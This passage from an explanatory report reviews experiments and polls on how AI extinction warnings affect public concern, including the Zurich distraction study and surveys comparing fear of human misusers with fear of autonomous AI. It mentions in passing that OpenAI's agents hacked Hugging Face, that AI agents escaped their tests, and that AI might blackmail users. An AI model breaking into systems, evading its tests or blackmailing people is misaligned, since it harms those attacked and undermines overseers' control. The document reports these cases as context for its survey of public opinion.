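Limited attention alone does not show that extinction headlines crowd out other worries about AI. Time spent reading about extinction might otherwise have gone to sport or celebrity news, and a frightening story about AI might make people more alert to its other dangers. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the argument into premises and finds them largely unsupported. Some critics think extinction stories displace more than AI's present harms. The journal article *AI and the falling sky* lists existential risks unrelated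 to AI and AI's potential benefits among the neglected subjects.

### The Zurich experiments

Two political scientists at the University of Zurich, Hoes and Gilardi, tested the hypothesis in three online experiments, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They recruited 10,800 people through Prolific, the website Rethink Priorities had used, and preregistered each experiment, recording their hypotheses and methods in advance. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part twice.

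In each experiment, one group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as an existential threat. A second group read five about its present dangers, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi started with real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

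Participants then rated existential risks, present harms and benefits. In the first experiment they rated how likely AI was to cause each outcome or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question might mix up an outcome's probability with its severity, so in the second experiment they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. The third experiment included all three questions.

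Readers of the catastrophe headlines rated AI as more capable of causing an existential catastrophe than the control group did, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 points in the third. The average would rise by 0.25 if one reader in four moved up one point and the rest did not change their rating.

The distraction hypothesis concerns how the same headlines affected ratings of present harms:

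| Question about present harms | Experiment and scale | Effect of catastrophe headlines | Adjusted P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can AI cause them? | First, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Can AI cause them? | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Can AI cause them? | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| How likely are they? | Second, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| How likely are they? | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
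| How significant would they be? | Second, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| How significant would they be? | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A low P-value means that chance alone would rarely produce such a difference, and researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. The adjustment matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses, and testing that many would probably produce some apparent effects by luck.

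Six of the seven estimates are rises, though only one is clearly more than chance. The only fall, −0.42, is the study's best evidence for distraction. It just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and it did not reappear in the third experiment, which was larger and had each participant rate every statement instead of one from each category. A rough calculation from the published figures gives a plausible range for the third experiment from a fall of 0.2 points to a rise of 0.4, so a large fall is unlikely but a small one is still possible. Half of the people in the second experiment were British and everyone in the third was American, so Hoes and Gilardi never repeated the test on British readers.

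They concluded that they did "not find consistent evidence" of distraction. The title of their article is firmer. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said more cautiously that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. Some supporters of extinction warnings overstated the opposite effect. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, claimed that the warnings seemed "to clearly increase" concern about present harms. They did in the first experiment, but the later ones gave the claim only weak support.

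People in all the groups were more worried about present harms. In the third experiment they rated existential risks as less likely than present harms, and AI as less capable of causing them. But they rated the two as about equal in impact, which is strange if they were picturing human extinction. Hoes and Gilardi use "existential" and "catastrophic" almost interchangeably, and participants may have imagined something that many people would survive.

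### Machines or misusers in the headlines

The published article does not show whether any catastrophe headline blamed people misusing AI, because the headlines are in an online appendix. But its definitions suggest that they were about machines. Hoes and Gilardi describe the existential risk narrative as the idea that AI systems could "elude human control" as they advance, and they put harmful uses, such as deepfake pornography and misinformation, under immediate risks. Gilardi had made the same distinction in an earlier article with other colleagues, according to the University of Stuttgart's *What are the dominant narratives about generative AI?* (2024).

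A terrorist who uses AI to make a virus does not fit this division, because he is misusing AI but the harm would be enormous and in the future. The experiments therefore probably show how people respond to headlines about runaway machines, not to headlines that blame a bad actor. Stories about terrorists might make readers more worried about ordinary criminals who use AI, since both involve people misusing a tool, or they might make AI fraud look trivial.

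### What a rating can miss

The participants read five headlines once and answered questions soon afterwards. Someone who follows the news for a month after a major warning sees far more headlines, and may also see fewer stories about other subjects because editors have limited space. The experiment did not include this competition for space.

On a rating scale, a participant can also give both extinction and job losses a nine out of ten, whereas a voter has to decide which one to ask a candidate about. In their first two experiments, Hoes and Gilardi also asked people to rank outcomes, which is closer to the competition critics describe, but the article includes no figures for the rankings.

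The questions may also have hidden a loss of attention by reminding people of present harms they had stopped thinking about. Hoes and Gilardi named the harms and asked people to rate them, whereas McCombs and Shaw let voters name their own concerns. If extinction headlines make people forget about biased algorithms without changing their opinion of them, these experiments would not detect it.

The experiments are good evidence about people's opinions, which still matter. The 10,800 participants gave little sign of the effect that some critics claim, in which readers of doomsday stories come to regard present harms as unimportant. Those critics now need to explain this result.

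### A whole article instead of headlines

A longer text can have larger effects. In a survey experiment published in *Science Communication* in 2025, Americans read either a definition of AI or the definition followed by a mock news article. One article (426 words) was headlined "The Benefits of AI: Better Lives for Us All". The other (405 words) described the risks of AI in the same areas, such as jobs, health care, public safety and education. On education, the first article promised personalised teaching, while the second warned that students might never learn to write and would spend more time with mobile devices than with teachers.

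The researchers surveyed 3,165 people in May 2024, using a commercial panel matched to the census by age, gender, education, region and race. They measured opinions on seven-point scales and compared each group with people who had read only the definition. Support for developing AI was 0.67 points lower among people who read about the risks and 0.24 points higher among those who read about the benefits. People who read about the risks also expected AI to do more harm in areas such as jobs and health care (0.80 points higher), and rated federal regulation as slightly more important (0.21 points higher). Reading about the benefits did not reduce support for regulation.

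The paper reports the same two figures, 0.67 and 0.24, for a separate question about whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks, so one pair may be a copying error. The researchers also removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on a mock article, but the control group had no article to read. This left 1,330 people in the control group and fewer than 900 in each of the others. Careful readers may differ from other people, so part of the gap could come from who remained in each group. Comparing the two groups that read articles avoids most of this problem, and their results were also far apart.

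The experiment did not test the distraction hypothesis, because its articles were about everyday life, not extinction. But it gives a reason to doubt that people have a fixed amount of worry to divide among issues, because the worry of those who read about AI's risks spread beyond the subjects in the article. They had less faith in science to solve problems, by 0.22 points, and agreed more strongly, by 0.31 points, that scientists should understand all the problems AI might cause before releasing more of it.

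An earlier American experiment, *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, did mention the end of humanity, in a single sentence that also said AI would bring many dangers and disrupt lives. Among people who read it, 55 per cent supported developing AI, compared with 58 per cent of those who read no such message and 59 per cent of those who read a positive one. Adding pictures of menacing film robots made no difference. The team behind the *Science Communication* experiment suspected that one sentence was too little to affect people much. If they are right, an experiment with five headlines may also understate the effects of weeks of coverage, including any distraction from other worries.

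### Editors, lawmakers and funders

The strongest remaining version of the hypothesis is that extinction warnings distract institutions, whatever their effect on readers. A minister may know that voters care more about fraud and jobs but still spend the week on extinction because famous scientists asked for it. A foundation may move its grants for the same reason. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, counts the Zurich experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open the questions about regulators, funding and expertise. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can create a "visibility gap" around harms that researchers have already documented.

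The Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 is some of the best evidence that extinction warnings crowd out other worries on policy agendas. Three of its four discussions of risk covered subjects such as misuse and loss of control, and only one covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers replied that they were not playing down bias or misinformation, and that national governments and existing international bodies were better placed to deal with them. That is a fair reason for one summit's agenda, but it would be less convincing if those bodies had also turned their attention to extinction.

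Extinction headlines do not seem to have crowded out other worries that autumn. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued days before the summit, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. In Britain, a House of Lords committee pushed back against the warnings, saying that fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. Most of the near-term dangers on the committee's list, including cyberattacks, terrorist content and disinformation, involve people misusing AI.

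When the Zurich article appeared, Narayanan, whose objection the BBC had printed, wrote that he had been wrong about distraction and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He separated the effect on individual opinions from the effect on the coalitions that lobby for laws, and thought neither fear had come true. His example was the executive order, on which campaigners on present harms and campaigners on extinction had helped each other despite their general unwillingness to work together. His reversal deserves some weight because he had publicly defended the hypothesis, but one American order is a narrow basis for a view about lawmaking in general.

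Funding for work on AI's present harms also continued, at least at first. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave $1.33 million over three years to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, up from a 2021 grant of $570,000 over five years. In November 2023 ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for such work. Nobody can know what they would have given if the extinction statement had never appeared. Foundations can also take months to change course, so these early grants are weak evidence about later years.

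*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argues that policy attention and funding are already being diverted to a hypothetical danger, and cites rising research costs as an example. But rising costs don't show that the money would otherwise have gone to another problem. The paper's warning that people may come to accept present harms as the "inevitable price" of averting a future apocalypse is harder to dismiss. Someone could accept surveillance on those terms and still rate it as very serious, so the ratings in the Zurich experiments would not reveal the change.

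Evidence is missing on whether editors cut back on stories about other AI harms after extinction warnings. A direct test would compare the number and prominence of stories about bias, fraud and job losses in the weeks before and after a major warning. The averages that Allaham and colleagues published cannot show whether either fell. The evidence about governments and funders comes mostly from 2023, when extinction warnings were new, and not from September 2026, when they reached a much larger audience.

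Worry about present harms could also crowd out worry about extinction. According to the LessWrong post, the campaign against present harms has damaged the campaign against extinction in Washington, because the word "safety" has become "anathema" to the Trump administration and many in Congress. The writer also expects these officials to listen to the case about extinction once someone has the chance to explain it. These are one writer's impressions. A commenter on the post noted that evidence that extinction warnings do not reduce concern about present harms does not settle whether warnings about present harms reduce concern about extinction. One group in Hoes and Gilardi's study read only about present harms, but their article does not discuss whether those readers became less worried about extinction.

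## Which warnings raise concern or move people to act

Since late 2022, several groups have tested which warnings about AI worry people most and whether worried people then act. Many of the samples were small, and most of the people running the tests wanted the public to take AI's dangers more seriously.

### Fear and something to do

A fear appeal is a message that tries to change behaviour by frightening people. Psychologists have studied fear appeals mainly in health campaigns, and have generally found that fear moves people more when they also see something effective they can do. In an experiment from the 1960s, students at Yale read a booklet about the dangers of tetanus that urged them to get vaccinated. About 3 per cent of them did. Among students who also received a campus map showing the health centre, and advice on fitting a visit into their week, about 28 per cent did. Frightened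 people who see no way to act may decide that the danger is exaggerated, or stop thinking about it.

Extinction warnings rarely include advice on what readers can do. It is up to companies to check their customers and engineers to build off-switches, so a newspaper reader can do little about terrorists or runaway machines except ask lawmakers to require such measures. Readers will see little point in asking unless they think the laws would work.

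Johanna, a master's student at Oxford, tested the effects of fearful and hopeful messages about AI in an experiment with 1,200 Americans. She randomly assigned them to a control group or to read one of three articles. One covered only the risks of AI, another stressed promising work on reducing them, and the third moved from fear to hope. The article on risks alone raised ratings of existential risk the most. On a seven-point scale, 9 per cent of its readers chose the highest rating, compared with 2 per cent of the control group. Readers found it less credible, but it also increased support for a six-month pause in some AI development the most.

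All three articles raised support for a federal agency to regulate AI. The hopeful one raised it slightly more than the others, but chance could explain the differences between them. An automatic summary on the Effective Altruism Forum nevertheless said that a hopeful appeal "creates greater support for AI regulation". People who expected regulation to work were more likely to support it, as the tetanus experiment might suggest. But Johanna did not randomly assign that belief, and people who already like regulation may simply be more optimistic about it.

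She warned that she had tested too many things without firm hypotheses. She also used only one article for each tone, so some other difference between the articles could explain the results. The experiment cannot show whether readers respond more to warnings about misusers or about machines, because every article blamed both.

Campaigners against nuclear weapons have faced a similar choice between fear and hope. NTI's *Risky Business*, a test of stories about nuclear weapons, accepts that fear might get people to act at once but aims for lasting commitment. It therefore asked people whether they "personally can do something" to bring a world without nuclear weapons closer. Tests of AI warnings have mostly measured how worried people are.

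### Before and after a news story

The Existential Risk Observatory, the campaign group that disputed RAND's study, ran two tests with real news items. *Paper Summary* (Otto, 2023) describes the first, in which Alexia Georgiadis recruited 500 American and Dutch adults through Prolific and showed each of ten items to 50 people. The items included a CNN report on Stephen Hawking's warnings, a video by the YouTuber PewDiePie, and articles from Vox, the Washington Post and Dutch newspapers.

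Participants listed the events they thought most likely to cause human extinction in the next century, and estimated the chance that AI would do so. They answered again after reading or watching one of ten items. The average estimate rose from 13.5 to 20.3 per cent. Depending on the item, between 26 and 64 per cent of participants added AI to their list or moved it higher. People who became more aware of the danger were no keener on military involvement in AI development.

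The second test, in April 2023, used seven new items and 350 Americans, again 50 for each item:

| Item | Added AI to their list or moved it up | Rise in average estimate of extinction by AI | Rise in average concern, on a scale of 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Economist, on stopping AI "going rogue" | 52% | About 8 points | 1.5 |
| CNN, interview with Stuart Russell | 48% | 9 points | 1.5 |
| CNBC, the psychologist Gary Marcus on a six-month pause | 48% | 9 points | 1.3 |
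| Time, Eliezer Yudkowsky on shutting AI down | 48% | 11 points | 1.3 |
| Time, Barten and Yampolskiy on uncontrollable AI | Between 30% and 48% | About 4 points | 1.3 |
| Fox News, article on Geoffrey Hinton's warning | About 30% | About 4 points | 0.9 |
| Fox News, video on the White House's response | About 30% | About 8 points | 0.7 |

Otto Barten, the Observatory's director, co-wrote one of the two Time articles. His article did worse than most of the others on the extinction estimate, and he deserves credit for publishing that result.

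So few people saw each item that most of the ranking means little; the gap between The Economist's 52 per cent and CNN's 48 per cent is two people. The Observatory concluded that trusted outlets persuade people more, since over 80 per cent of participants had some trust in The Economist, CNBC, CNN and Time, while under 60 per cent on average trusted Fox News. But each outlet supplied a different story, so researchers would have to show people the same article under different outlets' names to separate the effect of trust from that of content. Prolific's volunteers are also unusual. Peter Wildeford, of Rethink Priorities, commented that about three-quarters of them had voted for Joe Biden, which may explain some of the distrust of Fox News.

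The more serious weakness is that neither test had a control group. Someone who has just read that AI might wipe out humanity, and is then asked again what might do so, can guess the answer the researchers hope for. Some people would change their answer anyway when asked the same question twice. The share who moved AI up their list includes these chance rises and ignores any falls. A group that read about something else and answered both times would have shown how much of the change came from the news.

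The Observatory did not check how long the changes lasted. Its results are also of little use for understanding warnings about misuse, because the items in the second test, judging by their titles, were about AI escaping control or the need to pause it, and none were about terrorists.

Wilson described a similar result on the Effective Altruism Forum, from a pilot study of a three-minute explainer about superintelligence. The explainer used an analogy by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that compares humanity to a child who has to hire an adult to run a company. Wilson reported that after reading it, 52 per cent of readers were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, and 56 per cent were moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation.

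### An evening at Harvard

An audience at Harvard University heard the argument at greater length on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising objections he had gathered from colleagues, before the audience asked its own questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the audience's opinions at the start and the end.

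The audience's median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 per cent. People chose from seven ranges, and these figures are the midpoints of neighbouring ranges, so the median moved up by only one range. The mean rose much less, from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Of the 89 people who answered both times, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 did not change it.

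The 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject changed their estimates the most, with nine raising them and none lowering them. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have given more weight to the objections, such as the point that language models learn from human writing and so might understand human values better. But only two experts changed their estimates, so the drop may be due to chance.

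People who spend an evening on a book with that title are not typical. Before Soares spoke, 93 per cent of them agreed with the 2023 extinction statement, a far higher share than in polls of the American public. The audience's starting estimate of 50 per cent was ten times the median that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023, though the Harvard version asked people to assume that nobody would seriously impede the companies. Only half of the roughly 180 people present completed both surveys. Some of those who did may have given a higher number out of politeness, even though the poll was anonymous. Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of these problems. Soares was also measuring the effect of his own talk.

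The event suggests that an hour of argument can move people who are new to the subject and willing to listen. It does not show how people who would never have attended would respond to the same argument.

### One argument at a time

The news items and the Harvard talk each contained many arguments, so nobody can tell which ones worked. Katja Grace and Nathan Young of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, tested arguments separately. In *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, Grace describes a "casual little survey" of Americans in four rounds, the largest with 500 people. Each person estimated the chance that very advanced AI would lead to humanity's extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one of eleven arguments, and estimated again.

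One of the eleven was a decoy. Its introduction presented it as an explanation of how AI might threaten humanity, but it contained only an argument that AI might contribute a great deal to music production.

In the largest round, 20 per cent of people raised their estimates, 15 per cent lowered them and 65 per cent gave the same answer. The average rise for the real arguments was about 1.3 points, far less than the Observatory had found. The texts were much shorter, which may explain part of the gap. The arguments fell roughly into three groups:

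| Effect on estimates | Arguments |
|---|---|
| Raised them most | People with far more power may choose a future that others find catastrophic; AI speeds up and spreads dangerous technologies; events move too fast for people to steer |
| In between | AI becomes a cleverer second species; capable AI agents pursue the wrong goals; people hand most decisions to better machines |
| Raised them least | Nobody understands how AI works inside; competition leads to results nobody wants; AI will have large effects; AI will make music; experts take the risk seriously |

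Grace described the top group of arguments as being about normal human processes getting out of hand, and placed arguments about "bad new agents" below it. Her survey is therefore the closest thing to evidence that people find human causes more convincing than machines with their own goals.

The argument about dangerous technologies is the closest to misuse. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* summarises it as the claim that AI will make harmful inventions arrive sooner and put them within reach of more people. The summary does not mention terrorists, but *Argument for AI x-risk from catastrophic tools* (Grace, Young and Hart, 2024) discusses whether AI could help "malicious actors" obtain dangerous pathogens. The argument about powerful people resembles the fear of permanent tyranny. It requires only that some people gain the power to impose what they want, even if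 none of them are criminals.

The ranking of the arguments is not very reliable. The decoy, an argument about music, raised people's estimates more than two of the real arguments did, and people rated it the third most compelling. Only about 45 of the 500 people read each of the eleven arguments. Some of the changes the Observatory reported might have looked less impressive if it had included a decoy.

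The survey also suggests that appeals to authority persuade people poorly. The argument from expert opinion did worst, although campaigners often use it, most famously in the 2023 statement. One reader of AI Impacts suggested that the argument may have sounded reassuring, because it cites experts who put the risk at around 5 per cent or lower, while the average participant had started at 24 per cent.

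Counterarguments also affected people's estimates. In the first round, the researchers printed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates while 7 raised them. When the researchers removed the counterarguments, estimates rose on average. A journalist who quotes a sceptic after a warning, as the BBC did in 2023, may therefore undo much of the warning's effect on readers, though 40 people is a small sample.

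### Jobs, children and weapons

These tests measured belief or worry, but Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked people which messages would do most to get them to act, for example by signing a petition or getting in touch with a representative. They surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 and weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and 2024 presidential vote.

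They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each respondent answered 15 questions, and each question showed four messages chosen at random. The respondent picked the most and the least compelling of the four. This method, called maximum difference scaling, forces people to choose, whereas on an ordinary rating scale they can call everything important. A message scores higher the more often people pick it as most compelling, and lower the more often they pick it as least compelling. A score near zero means that the two happened about equally often. Averaging the messages on each theme gave this order:

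| Theme | Place | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 1st | Did well however the message was worded |
| Children | 2nd | The most consistent scores; strong among women and people over 65 |
| Weapons of mass destruction | 3rd | Strongest among Trump voters and the oldest people |
| Inequality and mental health | 4th and 5th | One unpopular message pulled mental health down |
| Existential risk | 6th | Worst or second worst in most groups |

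Weapons of mass destruction were the only theme close to the misuse warnings in the news, and messages about them did better than messages about existential risk. The messages differed in many ways besides whether the threat came from terrorists or machines, so the gap doesn't show that people fear terrorists more. For example, people know that weapons of mass destruction exist, and a message about them doesn't have to claim that everyone will die.

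The ranking also counts against one of Trippenbach and colleagues' explanations, that people turn away from talk of extinction because they avoid reminders of their own death. Weapons of mass destruction are a reminder of death too, yet they ranked above inequality and mental health. The ranking fits their other two explanations better. One is that people underestimate exponential growth, which makes a sudden leap in AI's abilities hard to picture, and the other is that people pay more attention to dangers that affect their own lives. Trippenbach and colleagues concede that they have no direct experimental evidence for any of the three in the case of AI.

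They also overstate the main result in their abstract, which says existential risk comes last "across all demographics". In the body of the paper, it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank that employs one of them, repeated the stronger version in its summary, *From catastrophic to concrete*.

In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs, the winning theme, but rarely saw them as a political matter and often thought it was up to them to retrain. A message can therefore rank first without leading anyone to sign a petition. The survey also only ranked the messages, so the extinction messages may have moved some people despite coming last of six. It did not record whether anybody later signed or wrote anything.

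Trippenbach and colleagues found some evidence of how people behaved in Google searches. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked when the 2023 statement appeared but were still very low. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when newspapers reported that a 16-year-old had killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot. This fits their argument, although people frightened by the 2023 headlines might have searched for something else, such as "will AI kill us".

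The researchers work for organisations that run or advise public campaigns, and they openly aim to mobilise people. They believe the extinction risk is real and don't claim that it matters less than jobs. They hope that anger about everyday harms will lead to rules, such as safety tests before release and independent audits, that also guard against catastrophe. They admit that lawmakers might stop at narrower rules, such as age limits on chatbots, which would do nothing about a terrorist or a runaway system.

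### After Hugging Face

Trippenbach and colleagues ran their survey nine months before OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, and almost a year before Coxon's resignation. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the American research firm Engagious, gives some indication of what a real incident can change. The firm held focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women in July and August 2026. In a dial test, people turn a dial as they listen to show how they feel about each part of a message.

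In July the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. By August the details of the Hugging Face attack were public, and the researchers replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of the attack, which they report had a "sizable persuasive effect". Most participants had never heard of the attack, and many were horrified. Dangers that had sounded like fearmongering in July now seemed plausible.

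This agrees with the AI Impacts survey, in which expert opinion did poorly, but the evidence is weak. Engagious gives no figures, and the researchers changed other parts of the script between the rounds, including an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction, so the incident may not explain all of the improvement.

Both rounds were part of an effort to find a winning argument for regulation. The resulting script's section on future dangers lists people who cause catastrophe with AI, people who use it to gain control over others, and AI that threatens humans by itself. The example that made these dangers believable was a machine doing something nobody had asked for. It may therefore have made warnings about terrorists more believable too, although it was not evidence about them. Participants' own comparisons were with machines, including those in *Terminator* and *2001: A Space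 Odyssey*.

The groups supported six specific measures, such as a kill switch and a duty to report incidents, whether or not they feared a catastrophe. Conservatives preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general. Some liberals doubted that any rules would work, and one woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" If Johanna's findings are right, such doubts could stop a frightened person from supporting a law.

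### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have changed only whether a person or a machine causes the disaster. The closest is *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2025). Its four preregistered experiments, with 2,702 people, described an AI as autonomous, able to feel, both or neither. Describing it as autonomous made people see AI as more threatening but did not change which policies they preferred. A writer who stresses that AI is autonomous may therefore frighten readers without changing the rules they want. But none of the descriptions involved a human villain or the end of humanity.

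To settle the question, researchers could write two versions of a news story in which an engineered virus kills everyone. Both would have the same headline and the same scientist giving the same probability. In one version, an extremist group uses an AI system to design the virus and releases it. In the other, the AI system designs the virus to pursue a goal its developers never intended, and tricks a laboratory into making it. Some participants would read a third version, which says AI "could be weaponised" but names no culprit, as newspapers have done. A control group would read an article of the same length about something harmless.

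Half of the people reading each warning would also learn about a law that might prevent the disaster and how to ask their representative to support it. This would test whether people frightened by a warning need to be told what they can do before they will act, and whether that need is equally strong for both versions.

After people read the article, the researchers should first ask them to describe in their own words what might happen. If many readers of the extremist version describe a robot uprising, they already had that idea and the article did not replace it. People would then rate the danger, say who was to blame, and choose among remedies, including identity checks on customers, off-switches and a pause in development. Finally, the researchers would give them a link to a real petition and record who signed. A second survey a month later would show which effects had lasted.

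A test comparing two frightening stories would need a much larger sample than most of the tests so far. Hoes and Gilardi's catastrophe headlines moved ratings by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, and the difference between two such stories is probably smaller. If it were half as large, and answers varied by about one point, the test would need roughly 1,000 people for each version to have a good chance of detecting it. The Observatory had 50 people for each item.

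However carefully researchers wrote the stories, they would still differ in the motives readers are asked to believe. Readers may doubt that extremists would want to kill everyone, including themselves, or that a machine would want anything at all. Researchers cannot hold this constant, because it is part of what separates the two claims, but they can ask people how believable they found the story. They could also add a pair of versions in which the virus kills millions and most people survive. Warnings about misuse might be more effective in these versions, where the claim is closer to what the evidence supports.

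Some of this evidence may come from ORI's *The End of the World*, a project on public views of human extinction and other global catastrophes. It began in May 2025 with funding from the US National Science Foundation and runs until April 2028. The plan includes nationally representative surveys and experiments with different warnings.

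## What polls show people fear: misusers or machines

The most direct comparison is in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey of American adults published on 30 September, three weeks after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. The pollsters asked which concerned people more, humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents harming humanity. Fifty-two per cent said they were more concerned about humans, and 33 per cent said AI agents. Another 2 per cent volunteered that there would be no harm, and 12 per cent gave no opinion.

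In the same poll, 73 per cent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. The two results together do not show that most Americans fear somebody will use AI to wipe out humanity, because Quinnipiac did not ask that. "Harm to humanity" can include fraud, election lies and war, and Quinnipiac did not specify who or what would be responsible in the question about survival. Someone who worries every day about scams, but thinks only a runaway machine could kill everyone, might well have chosen humans in the first question and "very concerned" in the second.

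A forced choice also hides how many people fear both. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported on 18 September that most Americans worry AI models will act on their own to harm people, so fear of machines extends well beyond Quinnipiac's 33 per cent. *US public attitudes towards artificial intelligence (Wave 2 of Pulse)*, a 2025 survey of about 5,600 adults, found that people who agreed with a statement about one kind of AI risk tended to agree with statements about the others. More respondents agreed that ethical problems matter when the statement did not contrast them with "speculative" risks.

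Even so, a 19-point gap is large, and it appeared after a summer of news about AI agents escaping their tests. People are more used to criminals and governments misusing new technology than to machines acting on their own, which may explain why they still feared misuse more after that news.

Other polls blur the distinction between people misusing AI and AI itself causing harm. In September 2025 the campaign group Demand Progress asked in its *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) whether AI "could be used in ways that are dangerous", for instance by developing biological, chemical or nuclear weapons "or blackmailing users". Sixty-three per cent said yes. Somebody has to use AI to make a weapon, but in the blackmail example the user is the victim and the AI may be doing the blackmailing.

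ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) has a similar ambiguity. The network, the *Washington Post* and the polling company Ipsos surveyed 2,545 adults in October. According to The Pulse of NH, which reprinted the article, the share who saw a high risk was 73 per cent for "AI hacking secure computer systems", 65 per cent for many jobs disappearing, and 33 per cent for human extinction. Some respondents probably pictured criminals using chatbots, while others remembered OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face.

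### How the question changes the answer

Polls have found that anywhere from 4 to 73 per cent of Americans fear or expect that AI will end humanity. The polls were taken in different years, but much of the difference arises because they asked different questions.

Polls that ask whether people are "concerned" produce high figures. Rethink Priorities (2023) pointed out that respondents may be reporting how likely they think extinction is, how bad it would be, or how anxious they feel. Someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand could reasonably be very concerned, because everyone would die.

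Asking how likely extinction is avoids some of this confusion, but the answers depend on the time limit. In a 2023 YouGov poll with no time limit, 44 per cent thought it very or somewhat likely that AI would cause human extinction. Soon afterwards, Rethink Priorities found that 9 per cent thought it at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22 per cent within 50 years.

Poll results also depend on the answers people can choose from. The research company Public First asked 2,064 adults for Politico on 13–15 September 2026 how great the risk was that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17 per cent said it was "almost certain", 20 per cent called the risk significant and 26 per cent called it moderate. Without the people who said "moderate", the majority in the headline falls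 to 37 per cent, close to the 33 per cent who saw a high risk in the ABC poll. Landymore's (2026) headline, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, went further than the poll, which had asked people to judge a risk, not to say how frightened they were.

Some people give answers that are hard to reconcile. In an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 adults for Yahoo News, 53 per cent thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63 per cent that it would become too advanced for humans to control, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* (2025) reported that 61 per cent also thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. At least 24 per cent must therefore have called both uncontrollable AI and permanently inferior AI likely.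 These answers do not strictly contradict each other, since people may call two rival outcomes "somewhat likely" when they are unsure. People who expect humans to use AI to destroy humanity can also believe that AI will never surpass human intelligence.

Although percentages look more exact, a few very large answers can distort the average, as they did in *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction*, the survey on the 2023 statement. The Existential Risk Observatory, the campaign group that tested news items on readers, has also asked for percentages. In a discussion of its *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, the group's researcher wrote that many people "just give a number", sometimes a high one, even if they do not see AI as an extinction risk.

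The Observatory therefore prefers an open question. It asks people to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years, and counts anyone who names AI, robots or computers. The share was 7 per cent in December 2022, 12 per cent in April 2023, 15 per cent in April 2024, 24 per cent in December 2025 and 34 per cent by the end of August 2026, according to the Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*.

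The titles are too strong for a survey of 300 people on Prolific, who do not represent "the US public". Otto, the Observatory's director, called the method rough and said he did not find the 24 per cent very meaningful by itself. With samples of this size, chance could account for the rise from 12 to 15 per cent, but probably not for the rise from 24 to 34.

The question is also better at finding people who fear machines than people who fear misusers. Someone who expects terrorists to design a virus with AI might write only "a pandemic" or "biological weapons", and the Observatory would count that person as unaware of AI's dangers.

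The lowest figure for AI comes from asking people to pick one cause. In Rethink Priorities' April 2023 survey, 42 per cent chose nuclear war as the most likely cause of human extinction, 8 per cent a pandemic and 4 per cent AI.

| What the pollsters asked | Poll | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How concerned are you that AI could threaten human survival? | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
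| How great is the risk that AI will destroy humanity? | Politico, in The Express Tribune, September 2026 | 63% moderate or greater |
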